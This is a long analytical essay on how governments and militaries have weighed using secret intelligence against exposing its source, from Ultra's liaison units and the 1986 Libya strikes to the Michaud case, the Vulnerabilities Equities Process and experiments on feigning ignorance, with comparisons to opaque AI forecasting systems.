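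Shortly after the sinking, the Admiralty's Operational Intelligence Centre asked Hinsley to London to explain how traffic analysis worked. Two of its senior officers, Rear Admiral Jock Clayton and Commander Norman Denning, attended. Hinsley later became the Admiralty's trusted interpreter of Bletchley's work. Bletchley Park repeats a story that the Home Fleet once asked the Admiralty for the source of a report and received the one-word answer "Hinsley". If the story is true, the fleet was still acting on a conclusion without being given the reasons, but it knew whose conclusion it was, and people at the Admiralty had heard him explain his method.

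### The Special Liaison Units

Commanders in the field could not call in a codebreaker to explain a decrypt. Winterbotham formed Special Liaison Units to carry the decrypts to the commanders' headquarters. The first served in France in 1940, and about forty were operating by the end of the war.

Under the rules that took effect in April 1944, an officer had to learn what the source was before he could receive Ultra. He then read the regulations and signed a form saying he understood the penalties for breaking secrecy during or after the war. A commander who wanted to add an officer outside the listed posts had to ask London or Washington and give reasons. When an officer on the list changed jobs, he lost his access, and the commander had to vouch personally for his successor. The rules also advised against moving anyone who knew Ultra well to a post where the enemy might capture him.

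Bletchley sent the messages to each unit by radio, in ciphers that only the unit held. The liaison officer's standard procedure was to hand the message to the commander, wait while he read it, answer any questions and take it back for destruction. Recipients could not take a message outside the headquarters or send it on to anyone else. If they thought another commander should see it, they had to ask the unit or the original sender to deliver it. No headquarters below army group level could keep an original, and the unit logged every copy so that it could retrieve and destroy them all.

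Commanders could act on a decrypt if the action had another apparent cause. The US Army study in the NSA's records describes a decrypt that placed German vehicles in woods near Marburg. The air staff ordered a reconnaissance flight over an area including the woods, and the pilot reported a huge concentration. Fighter-bombers claimed more than 400 vehicles by the end of the day. In March 1945 another decrypt showed that two factories made all the medium howitzer ammunition for the German armies in the west. The Allies had known of both factories but not of their importance. The Ninth Air Force destroyed them within hours and also bombed at least two similar targets nearby so that its choice would not stand out.

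American headquarters also had an Ultra representative, an officer trained at Bletchley who evaluated the decrypts, compared them with other intelligence, and advised on how to use them safely. About 28 men did this work in Europe. Only two were regular soldiers, and lawyers made up the largest group. The representatives worked from a guarded tent or trailer and briefed the senior officers each morning. The rest of the staff might know a representative only as a "Russian Liaison" or a specialist in the German air force.

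Telling generals the source was not enough to win their confidence. Some representatives found they had to put on a show to hold their audience, though less so as the value of the decrypts became clear. At the US Ninth Army, the representative told the commander that other intelligence had underestimated the German garrison of Brest by half. Within a week a count of prisoners proved him right, and the army's senior officers listened to him from then on.

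In the winter of 1944–45, a tactical air commander in Europe wanted only to attack, and he urged a strike that he thought would neutralise the German air force. Ultra and other sources pointed to a German raid, and his staff persuaded him to fly dawn patrols over his own airfields as well. When German fighters arrived on New Year's morning, Allied aircraft were already in the air and kept them busy until others could take off. *Glorious* had neglected the same precaution, but this time an officer who knew the source was on hand to argue for it. The study draws on the representatives' reports of their own usefulness, written after a victory, so cases in which they were wrong or ignored are probably missing.

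Commanders' confidence in Ultra also made the secret harder to keep. The representatives reported that commanders at times found the temptation to use Ultra without cover almost irresistible, and that daily reminders and orders from above did not fully remove it. Nobody could check every tactical order before it went out.

### How many people to tell

A joint congressional committee that investigated the attack on Pearl Harbor concluded that American officials had guarded their decrypts of Japanese diplomatic messages too closely. In its view, they had valued the secrecy of the codebreaking above the information in the messages, and had left many policymakers without that information. It recommended giving commanders crucial intelligence together with the best estimate of what it meant. It said ranking officials deserved at least as much trust as the many technicians, translators and clerks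 who already knew the secret. The committee had the benefit of hindsight, and wider circulation might not have prevented the disaster, since no diplomatic decrypt had announced an attack on Pearl Harbor.

*Misplaced trust in signal security* (Times Higher Education, 2007), a review of a history by Rebecca Ratcliff, reports that in August 1943 the German U-boat command logged a warning from an agent inside the US Navy that the Americans were reading Enigma, and that the Germans did little about it. The warning was true, but they set it aside much as British officers had set aside Boniface.

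Axelrod and Iliev's model can be used to weigh the two dangers, though the calculation here is new. In their die example, the source is worth 5.77. If 400 people know the secret, about ten at each of forty headquarters, and each has one chance in a thousand of leaking it in a given year, the chance that nobody does is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.67. Multiplying both persistence and stealth by 0.67 lowers the value of the source to about 4.64. Telling these people is therefore worthwhile if it raises the average gain from using the source by about a quarter, which is a modest requirement if many of them would otherwise throw the reports away. However, the leak rate is a guess, and at one chance in a hundred the secret would almost certainly be out within the year. The calculation also assumes that every leak loses the source, but the warning of 1943 did not lose it.

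The same reasoning explains who was on the list. Each extra person adds a similar risk, or a greater one if the enemy might capture him, but the benefit of telling him depends on what he has to decide. An army commander chooses where to attack, and a corps commander under him can receive that decision as an ordinary order. In Europe, corps commanders learned of Ultra only when their corps were operating independently. Tiltman also gives a reason for telling some people who might seem not to need it. An officer who is likely to guess the secret is safer on the list, because he has signed the form and can be disciplined.

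### Recipients who never learned the source

Most of those who acted on Ultra were not on the list of people told about it, but some came to trust the information anyway. The French First Army fought under an American army group in 1944 and 1945. The Americans told its officers nothing about Ultra but gave them estimates of enemy strength that had been corrected with it. The estimates put the German forces facing the French at about a quarter of the French army's size, while the French believed the Germans outnumbered them four to one. According to an American officer's report in the USCIB review, the French protested indignantly for about six months and then began to have a fair degree of confidence in the estimates. He did not say why, but the French were fighting those Germans and could compare the estimates with the forces they met.

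The US Navy used a different disguise from Boniface for its commanders in the Atlantic. It sent them U-boat positions as estimates from radio direction-finding. Officers thought highly of direction-finding, so they acted on the reports, and the navy at large credited its success to excellent direction-finding. A false attribution works best when recipients trust the supposed source about as much as the real one deserves.

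A convincing attribution can also mislead recipients later. Ninth Air Force staff who analysed low-grade German signals noticed that ordinary fighters were always in the air at the same time as the new jets, but did not know why. They learned from Ultra that the fighters were protecting the jets during takeoff and landing, and published this as their own guess. Readers who saw such guesses come true would naturally overrate the analysts. If the analysts are right six times in ten by themselves and nine times in ten with Ultra, their readers will go on expecting nine when Ultra has nothing to offer. In the convoy example, that difference would change the decision on whether to turn the convoy.

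If an agency passed off an AI system's warnings as its analysts' judgment, commanders who distrust the analysts would ignore good warnings, and those who trust them would not expect the kinds of mistakes that only a machine makes.

### What anyone can vouch for

An Ultra representative could tell his general that a German headquarters had sent a message and that the British had read it. He could send questions back to Bletchley, and if bad weather had garbled a message, the liaison unit could hold it until someone had corrected it. Messages sometimes contained map references, and representatives could not tell whether these came from the German text or from a guess by one of Bletchley's advisers, though somebody at Bletchley knew. Freyberg had the same difficulty with his summary.

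An officer who presents a warning from an opaque AI system can describe the data that go into it, who built it and how often its warnings have been right. He may have no way to find out why it issued this warning or whether this one is wrong, so often he can vouch only for its record. The French case suggests that a record can eventually persuade sceptical soldiers who know nothing about the source, but it took months, and strength estimates are unusually easy to check. An army can count its prisoners whether or not it acted on an estimate, but a warning that a convoy will be attacked may be impossible to check once the convoy has changed course.

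Revealing how often a source has been right can be less dangerous than revealing the source. A commander who was told that the Allies were reading Enigma had a reason to believe the reports, but he also knew the whole secret. If a commander is told only that an AI system was right in 17 of its last 20 warnings, he learns that the system exists but not what it reacts to. He may reasonably want to see those 20 cases before he risks his ships on the next warning. A list of dates and warnings would let him judge whether they resemble the present case, but an enemy who obtained the list could compare it with their own movements on those dates to look for what triggered the warnings.

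## Government decisions on disclosure since 1986

A record of past warnings may persuade a commander, but allies, voters and judges usually ask to see the evidence. Since 1986 several governments have had to justify a bombing, a public warning or a prosecution with information from a secret source. Their speeches, court filings and published rules show how they weighed protecting the source against convincing other people.

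### Libya, 1986

Early on 5 April 1986 a bomb exploded in La Belle, a West Berlin discotheque popular with American soldiers. It killed three people, including two American soldiers, and injured about 230. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking service, was reading messages between Tripoli and the Libyan embassy in East Berlin. The agency's declassified history, now at the US National Archives, describes three of them. The first, which NSA reported on 26 March, showed that the embassy would use Palestinians to attack Americans. In the second, on 4 April, the embassy told Tripoli to expect results the next morning, but the message was too vague to prevent the attack. In the third, after the explosion, the embassy claimed success and boasted that nobody could detect Libya's involvement.

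American aircraft bombed Libya on 14 April. An official statement (Reagan Library, 1986) justified the strikes as self-defence under the UN Charter, which made sense only if Libya had ordered the Berlin bombing. On television that night, President Reagan gave the date and gist of all three messages and called the evidence "irrefutable". The British rules for Ultra had kept such details out of even the orders to troops. Any Libyan cipher clerk who heard Reagan could have found the three messages in the embassy's log. NSA's historian remarked that Second World War operations based on intercepts had plausible cover and that this one had none.

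Several former officials thought the damage to intelligence gathering was acceptable. Whittle (1986), in *Publicity to complicate U.S. spying, experts say*, quoted a retired admiral, Daniel Murphy, who said that a president accepts such damage to get the support of his country and his allies. George Carver, a former intelligence official, disagreed. He said that Reagan had disclosed so much detail that it might be a very long time before comparable intelligence turned up, and that Americans might die as a result.

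Some allies heard the evidence in private, from envoys Reagan sent to European capitals to describe the intercepts to heads of government in person. The others could have heard it the same way, so the speech mainly added public support. It did not convince everyone. According to Hersh's *Target Qaddafi*, West Germany challenged the claim that the evidence was irrefutable, and some NSA experts had doubts because the messages had bypassed the normal channels for translation. Later evidence supported the main conclusion, though. East German secret police files, which reached the Americans after the Cold War, indicated that the East Germans had known of the attack and condoned it.

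#### Whether Libya changed its ciphers

The best evidence of a loss is one sentence in the NSA history. On 18 April, four days after the speech, Tripoli told its posts abroad to cease cipher communications, according to the National Archives text. The halt may have been temporary, since a government may stop using a cipher for a month while it looks for the leak. Censors have blacked out part of what follows, so the published history does not show how long the halt lasted. One of the former officials whom Whittle interviewed expected the Libyans to return to electronic messages eventually, because the alternative was couriers.

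The speech may not have been the only cause of the order. An article in *U.S. News & World Report* had already indicated on 7 April that the Americans were reading Libya's messages. The Libyans had also just been bombed for an operation they thought nobody could trace to them, which might have prompted an inquiry even without the speech.

Later evidence counts against a lasting loss of access to Libyan ciphers. Libya used cipher machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly owned. The two services had weakened the firm's machines so that they could read the traffic. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, which draws on internal papers of both services, lists Libya as both a customer of the firm and an NSA target in the late 1980s. This does not prove that NSA was reading as much as before, but it makes the common claim that Reagan's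 speech cost America its access stronger than the evidence supports.

The danger also extended beyond Libya, since about thirty countries on the list used the firm's machines. Iran questioned a Crypto AG salesman about them after the bombing. The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century*, a reprint of a Washington Post investigation, concludes that Reagan appears to have jeopardised the whole operation. Iran still kept its machines, and in 1988 the Americans decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages, 80 to 90 percent of the total.

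Such a danger can escape notice. Suppose that the traffic of each of 29 customers was worth the same, and that the speech had a 60 percent chance of ending access to Libya's traffic and a 2 percent chance of ending access to each of the others'. The expected loss would be 0.6 for Libya and 28 × 0.02 = 0.56 for the other customers combined. An adviser who considered only Libya would have underestimated E by almost half. An agency that uses one AI system against many opponents would face the same problem, since one opponent could warn the others.

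NSA's reaction to the speech also made later intelligence less useful, even where the source survived. The agency's leaders were furious, and it stopped reporting on terrorism until it had a new system of restricted distribution, called Spectre. At first Spectre reports could travel only on paper, to named readers. The State Department and the White House staff complained that the reports arrived too slowly, and NSA had to loosen the rules.

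The Americans had used the source once before the bombing. On 27 March, the day after the first report, the State Department warned an East German envoy about a Libyan plot in West Berlin. The warning did not stop the attack, but it convinced the East Germans that the Americans had an agent in the planning group. The German investigator of 1917 had also suspected a person. German authorities later held a Libyan suspect, Yasser Chraidi, waited several weeks for evidence tying him to the bombing, and released him when none came. American officials told them to stop looking for a human source, because all the evidence was technical. A Berlin court convicted Chraidi in 2001, fifteen years after Reagan said publicly that the case was proved.

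### Ukraine, 2021 and 2022

Reagan disclosed intelligence after an attack, whereas the American and British governments disclosed it in the months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 to try to prevent the invasion. In November 2021 President Biden sent the CIA director, William Burns, to Moscow to tell the Russians what the United States knew, and his director of national intelligence briefed the NATO allies. On 3 December the Washington Post reported an American assessment that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops.

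The disclosures then became more specific. On 22 January 2022 the British Foreign Office named a Ukrainian politician it said Moscow was considering as the head of a puppet government. On 3 February American officials said that Russia planned to film a staged attack, with corpses and actors playing mourners, as a pretext for war. On 18 February, six days before the invasion, Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade.

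Officials have described the vetting only in outline. White House staff proposed wording, and the agencies that had collected the intelligence checked whether it would point to a source. The agencies could ask for changes or object. The government usually released a conclusion without its evidence. When a reporter asked the State Department's spokesman, Ned Price, for proof of the staged film, Price answered that his statement was the declassified information. The public could judge this unexplained claim only by the government's record, which included the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003.

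Other evidence made the larger claim easier to believe. Commercial satellites photographed the Russian camps, and people living nearby filmed trains loaded with tanks. These images let officials talk about the build-up without drawing attention to any secret source, as the reconnaissance aircraft from Malta had done for the convoys. The images could not show what Putin intended, which was what the allies disagreed about most. France's chief of defence staff later said that the Americans had been right and that French analysts had thought an invasion too costly for Russia to attempt. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the attack began and had to leave by road.

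The disclosures did not prevent the war. Burns, who helped run the policy, has argued that they denied Putin the false pretexts he wanted. The Western allies agreed on sanctions within days, but no one can say how much longer they would have taken without the warnings. Disclosing a plan can also make it harder to check whether the claim was true. If Putin had abandoned the staged film after hearing it described, the American claim would have looked false.

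Some of the drawbacks of disclosure were public. President Volodymyr Zelensky complained in January 2022 that the warnings were causing panic, and he later said Ukraine would have lost billions of dollars a month if he had prepared the population openly. Some American predictions were also wrong. Officials thought Kyiv might fall within days, and some gave 16 February as a likely date for the attack. In April 2022 NBC News reported that the US government had released some claims, including one that Russia might be preparing to use chemical weapons, on evidence that its own officials considered weak. Readers who could not tell which claims had strong evidence had reason to trust all of them less.

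It is unknown whether Russia closed any source as a result. No official has reported a loss, but a government would have good reason to hide one. The original decision to disclose is easier to defend than this uncertainty suggests. An intercepted invasion plan has low persistence, because it loses most of its value on the day of the invasion, so there was little to gain by saving it. A source close to Putin would remain valuable for years, so disclosure carried a much greater risk for such a source.

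### United States v. Michaud

Prosecutors have less freedom than Reagan and Biden had to choose how much to disclose, because the accused has a right to examine the evidence. NSA faced this problem when it began to help with drug cases in the 1980s. According to its history, the greatest threat was that defence lawyers would use this right to uncover the intercepts, though this seldom happened. Many drug agents saw little value in information that could help them catch a suspect but that they could not use in court.

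The problem became acute in the case of Playpen, a child abuse site reachable only through Tor, software that hides a user's network address. In 2015 the FBI took over the site and ran it for about two weeks. It used a flaw in the browser to send visitors' computers code that reported their real addresses. The FBI called this a network investigative technique. According to *Surveillance Technology and Graymail* (2018), the technique identified thousands of computers around the world, and by May 2017 it had led to 350 arrests in the United States and at least 137 prosecutions.

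One of the accused, Jay Michaud, asked to see the code. His lawyers said their expert could not otherwise check whether it had done only what the FBI claimed. In February 2016 Robert Bryan, a federal judge in Tacoma, ordered the government to disclose it privately to the defence. *Defense to judge* (SC Media, 2016) reports that the government asked him to reconsider and the defence moved to dismiss the case. In the *Order on Procedural History and Case Status* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2016), Bryan accepted that Michaud had a right to the code and that the government had reason to withhold it, which left only the question of what penalty to impose on the government.

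The judge excluded the evidence obtained with the technique. The government appealed, but gave up in March 2017. "Disclosure is not currently an option," the prosecutors wrote in a motion quoted in Reason's *Feds Drop Child Porn Charges*. They asked for a dismissal that would let them bring the charges again if they could one day reveal the code.

Nobody outside the government can check whether this was a good trade, but the reasoning is clear. The government gave up one prosecution out of 137. Revealing the flaw would have let the browser's makers fix it, ending its use in every later investigation. The trade depended on other judges, several of whom refused similar requests from other defendants. If all of them had ruled as Bryan did, keeping the flaw secret would have meant losing every contested case, and secrecy would have been justified only if the technique was worth more than all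 those cases together.

Lawyers call this kind of defence graymail because the accused can benefit by demanding secrets that the government would drop the charges to protect. Michaud's request also had a legitimate purpose, because a hidden method may contain an error and he could not look for one without seeing the method. Protecting the source therefore conflicted with proving its reliability. Staff who act on a warning can postpone this conflict by testing the system privately, but a defendant has no reason to accept the prosecution's own test results.

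Governments have sometimes used a cover story to act on intelligence without exposing its source. In 2013 Reuters reported that a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration passed on tips from intercepts and told agents to reconstruct the investigation so that it appeared to begin elsewhere, for example with a traffic stop. The agents called this parallel construction. It protects the source as a reconnaissance flight did, but the people deceived now are the judge and the accused, who cannot challenge evidence they do not know exists.

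An opaque system would make a case like Michaud's harder to settle. Bryan assumed in his order that an expert with the code could work out what it did. If investigators had found a suspect through an opaque system, full disclosure might expose the secret and still leave the defence not knowing why the system had identified that person.

### Software flaws and the Vulnerabilities Equities Process

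The Playpen technique also raised the question of whether the government should tell a software maker about a flaw it is using, which the court did not have to answer. Tor Browser is built on Firefox, and in 2016 Firefox's maker, Mozilla, asked the court to have the flaw reported to it first so that it could protect its other users. A government that keeps a flaw secret for its own use leaves everyone who runs the software exposed to anyone else who finds it.

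American agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to report a security flaw to the product's maker or keep it secret. The White House published the rules in November 2017. An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the maker must submit it to a review board that includes the intelligence agencies and the departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Energy and Commerce. The NSA runs the secretariat. Other agencies have five business days to say whether they agree with the proposal to report the flaw or keep it. If they cannot agree, the board votes, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. Each year, the board must reconsider every flaw it has kept secret.

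The criteria fall into four groups:

- the danger to the public, including how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm they could do with it, and whether a repair would reach most users;
- the value of the flaw for intelligence, military operations or criminal evidence, whether another method would serve, and whether reporting it would reveal a source or method;
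- the harm to relations with industry if people learned that the government had known;
- the same harm to relations with other countries.

The rules favour reporting a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in keeping it secret. They do not assign numbers or weights to the criteria, so two boards could apply them in good faith to the same flaw and disagree.

An agency deciding whether to report a software flaw faces a different tradeoff from the convoy staff. Reporting the flaw ends its use as a source once users install the fix, while keeping it secret puts the government's own citizens at risk. Let v be the yearly value of using the flaw, r the yearly chance that an enemy finds it, and H the harm if one does. Keeping the flaw secret for another year is worthwhile if v > rH. If v is 10 and H is 100, the agency should report the flaw once r exceeds 10 percent.

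Estimates of r differ. Researchers at the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of more than 200 attack tools in 2017 and found that outsiders discovered about 5.7 percent of the underlying flaws in a year. At that rate, a flaw has about a 75 percent chance of remaining unknown to others for five years. But an estimate of r also has to include theft from the owner, which caused the best-known loss. NSA had reportedly used EternalBlue, an attack on Microsoft Windows, for more than five years when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published NSA's own tool in April 2017. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many users had not installed it, and in May attackers used EternalBlue in the WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted British hospitals.

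#### Published counts

In 2015 NSA said that it had reported more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review. The figure does not show how serious the unreported flaws were, or how long NSA had used the others before reporting them. The government reported 39 flaws to makers or the public in the 2023 fiscal year, according to an official report. Ten of these had gone through the process in earlier years, which suggests that the yearly reconsideration sometimes changes a decision.

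That report did not give the number of flaws kept, so the public cannot tell whether the 39 disclosed were closer to 91 percent of the total or to 10 percent. Critics also object that agreements with companies or foreign partners can keep a flaw out of the process altogether. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside firm to unlock an iPhone belonging to one of the San Bernardino attackers, then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details. The process rests on executive policy, so a president can change it without Congress. A 2017 bill to put it into law did not pass.

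#### Flaws that AI models find

AI models can now search software for flaws much faster than people can, which may weaken the case for keeping any single flaw secret. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws and that more than 99 percent of them had not yet been repaired. It withheld the details but published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the findings. A fingerprint does not reveal the text it was made from, but the company can use it later to prove that it had the text when it published the fingerprint. A staff could similarly build a public record for a secret forecasting system by publishing a fingerprint of each warning and revealing the warning only once that would do no harm.

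Attackers can still exploit a flaw after it is reported, because the repair shows where the flaw was. They can compare the program before and after the repair, find the lines that changed, and attack users who have not updated. Anthropic reported that its model could turn published flaws in Linux into working attacks, so software makers may now have less time to get repairs to users.

An attack also reveals the flaw if the victim records the code used. In the earlier model, wide use of AI mostly threatens persistence. Two services that run similar models on the same program will probably find some of the same flaws, even if neither has used them. If r rose from 5.7 to 30 percent a year, the chance that a flaw would stay unknown to others for five years would fall from about 75 percent to 17 percent. At that higher rate, the agency in the example above should report the flaw at once. It may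 still want to hide that a model found it, since a batch of similar repairs could show an opponent what kind of flaw the model is good at finding.

### Intelligence gain and loss before a strike

Military planners face a related choice when a target is also a source. Suppose an army can bomb a radio relay that the enemy uses for orders, but is also reading the messages sent through it. The planners ask what the strike would achieve, what information they would lose, and whether another source could replace it. American doctrine calls this an intelligence gain/loss assessment.

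If the relay yields information worth 10 a week and has an 80 percent chance of lasting from each week to the next, its traffic is worth 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50. The army should bomb it only if the military benefit exceeds 50. If half the traffic would move to another link that the army can also read, the loss is 25, so the benefit only has to exceed 25. A cover story would not reduce the loss, because the strike destroys the source even if the enemy never suspects that anyone was listening.

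The practice matters most on computer networks, where the same access is often used for both spying and attack. The US joint doctrine for cyberspace operations (2018) calls for an assessment, as far as practicable, before an operation that could compromise intelligence collection. It warns that the assessment is complicated by other agencies and allied countries working on the same networks.

In 2010, the Washington Post reported on a 2008 dispute over an online forum that the CIA and the Saudi government ran to watch extremists. American commanders believed that fighters were using the forum to plan attacks on their troops in Iraq. The CIA argued that closing it would lose valuable intelligence, and the military argued that leaving it open would lead to more deaths. The military won and dismantled the forum. The operation also disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and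 Texas, a disruption neither side had taken into account.

### Who decides and who reviews

| Case | Who decided | Main test | Who could review the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 1986 | The president | Support for the strikes | Nobody beforehand; historians and a declassification panel decades later |
| Ukraine, 2021–22 | The White House, after the agencies vetted the wording | Effect on Russia and the allies against danger to sources | Mainly officials inside the government |
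| Michaud | The judge on the penalty, prosecutors on whether to disclose | A fair trial against the value of the technique | A higher court |
| Software flaws | A board of agencies | The four groups of published criteria | The National Security Council, and the board itself each year |
| Strike on a source | The commander, or his superiors if agencies disagree | Military gain against lost information | The chain of command |

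Only in Michaud's case could someone outside the executive impose a penalty for secrecy. Even Bryan could not force the government to reveal the code, but he could make it bear the consequences of withholding it. He did not have to judge whether the technique was worth more than the conviction. Such a penalty is useful because an agency that loses nothing by withholding its reasons has little incentive to estimate E carefully.

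GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, published its procedure for handling software flaws in 2018. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge with access to secret material, oversees how it works. The commissioner can see the flaws that the agency kept secret, which the American count leaves out, without adding much risk of exposure.

Review after the fact can take decades. *American Cryptology Book IV*, an earlier release of the NSA history, has the pages on the Libyan messages blacked out, although Reagan had described those messages on television. The fuller text became public only after an appeal to a government classification panel, in a case numbered 2016, at least thirty years after the speech.

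## Experiments and interviews on hiding knowledge and on using unexplained advice

Experimenters can put hundreds of people through the same decision and know each time which choice was best, whereas nobody can rerun the decisions recorded in government files with a different choice. Experimenters have tested two things that the naval staff with its convoy warning would have to do: behave as if it had no warning, and judge a warning that comes without reasons.

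### Giving up an early gain

In Wang's model, a player who sees that he should fail on purpose does so. Lee (2023), in *Feigning ignorance for long-term gains*, tested whether people can do this, using the laboratory game the model is based on. In this two-stage game of hide-and-seek, a player could spy on his opponent's choices. He could use what he saw to win the first stage, or pass up that gain so that his opponent would be less suspicious in the second.

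A smaller game with invented payoffs shows when a seeker with secret knowledge should hold back. A hider puts a coin in one of two boxes, and a seeker picks a box. The chance that the seeker has a peephole is one in three. The coin is worth 1 in the first round and 4 in the second, and between rounds the hider can pay 0.8 to block any peephole. If the seeker has one, blocking it saves her 2 on average, because he then wins the second coin half the time instead of every time. She should therefore pay if she thinks the chance of a peephole is above 0.4.

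Suppose she expects a peeping seeker to win every time. An honest seeker wins half the time, so a win raises her estimate of the chance that he is peeping from a third to a half, and she pays. The peeping seeker has then gained 1 and can expect another 2, for a total of 3. If he had lost on purpose, she would have concluded that he could not see, and he would have collected 4. Taking the first coin would have been better if it had been worth more than 2.

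A peeping seeker can't avoid suspicion by losing every time either, because a hider who expects this will find a loss as suspicious as a win. In equilibrium, the peeping seeker randomly takes the first coin two-thirds of the time, and the hider pays to block the peephole after half of the seeker's wins.

In Lee's experiment, a substantial share of the spying players failed to hold back, although holding back would have earned them more against the opponents they faced. They made this mistake even though they had mostly predicted correctly how suspicious their opponents would be. Players differed greatly in how readily they feigned ignorance, and they learned only moderately during the experiment. The people they spied on judged the danger accurately and mostly responded to it in the best way, unlike the naive opponent in Wang's model.

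The differences between players matter most when many people share a source. If eight commanders each have a 90 percent chance of restraining themselves through a campaign, the chance that all eight will is only 43 percent. The Ultra representatives noticed the same weakness and reported that daily reminders did not fix it. The British rules took the decision away from the commander who was most tempted. Such a rule looks more sensible when people may lapse than it does in the models, which assume that every owner carries out his best policy.

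Lee's players risked some money in a game and knew from its rules that spying was possible. A commander who holds back may lose men, which makes restraint harder, but he also answers to superiors and can be court-martialed for breaking the rules. The experiment is better evidence that people find restraint difficult than of how often officers would fail to show it.

### Using information slowly

In a two-stage game, a player has only one chance to hold back. When there are many rounds, he has to decide how much of his knowledge to use in each. Suppose a raider knows which of two islands holds gold, but a guard does not. In every round, the raider lands on one island while the guard watches one. The raider gains 1 if he lands on the island with the gold while the guard is on the other. The guard sees where the raider lands but not what he takes.

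In a single round, the raider should go to the right island, which gains him 0.5 on average. If he does this in the first of ten rounds, the guard will stay on that island afterwards, so his total is still 0.5. If he chooses his island by tossing a coin, he gains 0.25 a round and the guard learns nothing. If he tosses the coin for nine rounds and uses his knowledge in the tenth, he gains 2.75, or 0.275 per round. This average falls toward 0.25 as the game gets longer.

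In *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, Jacquemet and Koessler (2011) had dozens of volunteers play repeated games of this general type. The games looked alike but differed in how the informed player should use what he knew. As the theory predicts, the information was worth less per round in longer games, and it never left its holder worse off. Jacquemet and Koessler reported in 2011 that its value matched the theoretical figure in most cases. In the journal version (Jacquemet and Koessler, 2013), they wrote more cautiously that the value did not always match, though the general pattern held.

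The volunteers adjusted sensibly to the type and length of the game, but they could not ignore their information completely when that was the best policy. Even a small bias can reveal the information over many rounds. If the raider means to choose at random but lands on the right island 60 percent of the time, the guard will typically see 15 landings there and 10 on the other island after 25 rounds. Each extra landing multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so five of them raise the guard's confidence that it is the right island from 50 to 88 percent.

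Tossing a real coin would solve this if the raider obeyed it even when he knew it was wrong. A headquarters can also give the routine decisions to people who don't have the information and so can't be swayed by it, as the British did when they sent out search aircraft whose crews knew nothing about the decrypts.

Some players try to mislead their opponents rather than reveal nothing. Vega-Redondo and Yu studied the Chinos game, in which players hide coins in their fists and take turns guessing the total, so each guess hints at the guesser's own coins. In one version, the last player to guess correctly wins the prize, so early players should make guesses that reveal nothing about their coins. In the experiment they distorted their guesses instead and gained from doing so, although the gains shrank as the game went on. A naval staff that sent convoys on misleading detours might also fool its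 enemy for a while, but the detours would delay real ships.

### Imitating ignorance

A staff that has decided to hold back still has to work out what it would have done without the warning. *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation* (Mazor et al., 2026) tested how well people can do this. Mazor et al. recruited 1,001 English-speaking adults online. Battleship was played by 500 of them, who searched a grid of 25 squares for three hidden ships, and the other 501 played Hangman, guessing a hidden word letter by letter. Everyone played five ordinary games and five with the answer on the screen throughout, in which they earned a bonus for playing as if they could not see it.

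Most players were good at pretending not to know the answers. In Battleship, they needed 15.83 guesses on average when pretending and 16.05 when playing normally, a difference that chance could easily produce. Twenty people did not pretend and hit every ship without a miss. Without them, the averages were 16.11 and 15.94. Hangman players slightly overdid their ignorance, guessing 2.80 wrong letters when pretending and 1.94 in real games. They also made more wrong guesses on the words that real players found harder, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

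Pretenders imitated even small habits. When Battleship players have hit two neighbouring squares, they may have sunk a small ship or found part of the longer one, so they often try the next square along. Real players did this 52 percent of the time while the long ship was still afloat, and 4 percent once they had sunk it. Pretenders already knew what they had hit, but still checked 22 percent of the time in the first situation and 4 percent in the second. They also slowed down after a hit, as real players did.

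Afterwards, the participants watched replays of other people's games and tried to spot the pretenders. They were right 51 percent of the time in both games, no better than guessing. People who pretended well were no better at spotting other pretenders.

A simple computer program did better. It picked the pretender out of a pair of Battleship players 72 percent of the time, using each player's usual decision time, guess quality and number of irrational guesses. In Hangman, where it had to judge whether a game was real or pretended, it was right 60 percent of the time.

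The pretenders gave themselves away partly by overacting. Real Battleship players decided about 0.11 seconds faster when they hit than when they missed, and pretenders exaggerated the difference to 0.29 seconds. Their games were also too similar. The standard deviation of their number of misses was 1.61 in Battleship and 1.53 in Hangman, compared with 2.60 and 2.65 in real play. They avoided very lucky and very unlucky games, and in Hangman they tended to open with the same letter whatever the word.

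Pretenders did worst at predicting what would have come to mind without the answer. Shown the incomplete fruit name _A_A_A, 90 percent of real players tried B or N, because they thought of BANANA. Only 29 percent of pretenders who knew the word was PAPAYA did the same. Many of them knew to avoid P but did not see that most players without the answer would think of BANANA. A staff whose system forecasts an attack from an unlikely direction could make the same mistake. To look ignorant, it should prepare for the attack everyone would have expected, but the warning makes that attack harder to imagine.

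#### An observer with statistics

The human judges resemble the German investigators, who mostly examined particular odd meetings at sea and asked whether each seemed natural. An opponent with a computer can instead compare hundreds of decisions that each look ordinary.

Suppose he starts with a 5 percent suspicion that a staff has a source, and that his program, like the one for Hangman, judges each decision correctly 60 percent of the time. If the staff is pretending, about thirty of fifty decisions will look like pretence and twenty will not. Each verdict changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, as in the island game, so the ten extra verdicts of pretence raise his suspicion to about 75 percent. This assumes the fifty verdicts are independent, which would not be quite true if one planner with one set of habits made all the decisions.

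The enemy also has a harder task than the program had. Mazor et al. knew which games were pretended and could train the program on examples of each kind, but the enemy has no labelled examples of this staff pretending. He may, however, have records of its behaviour from before the source existed. If convoys used to turn back, blunder and arrive late in many different ways, and their blunders have since become suspiciously average, he can measure the change without knowing its cause.

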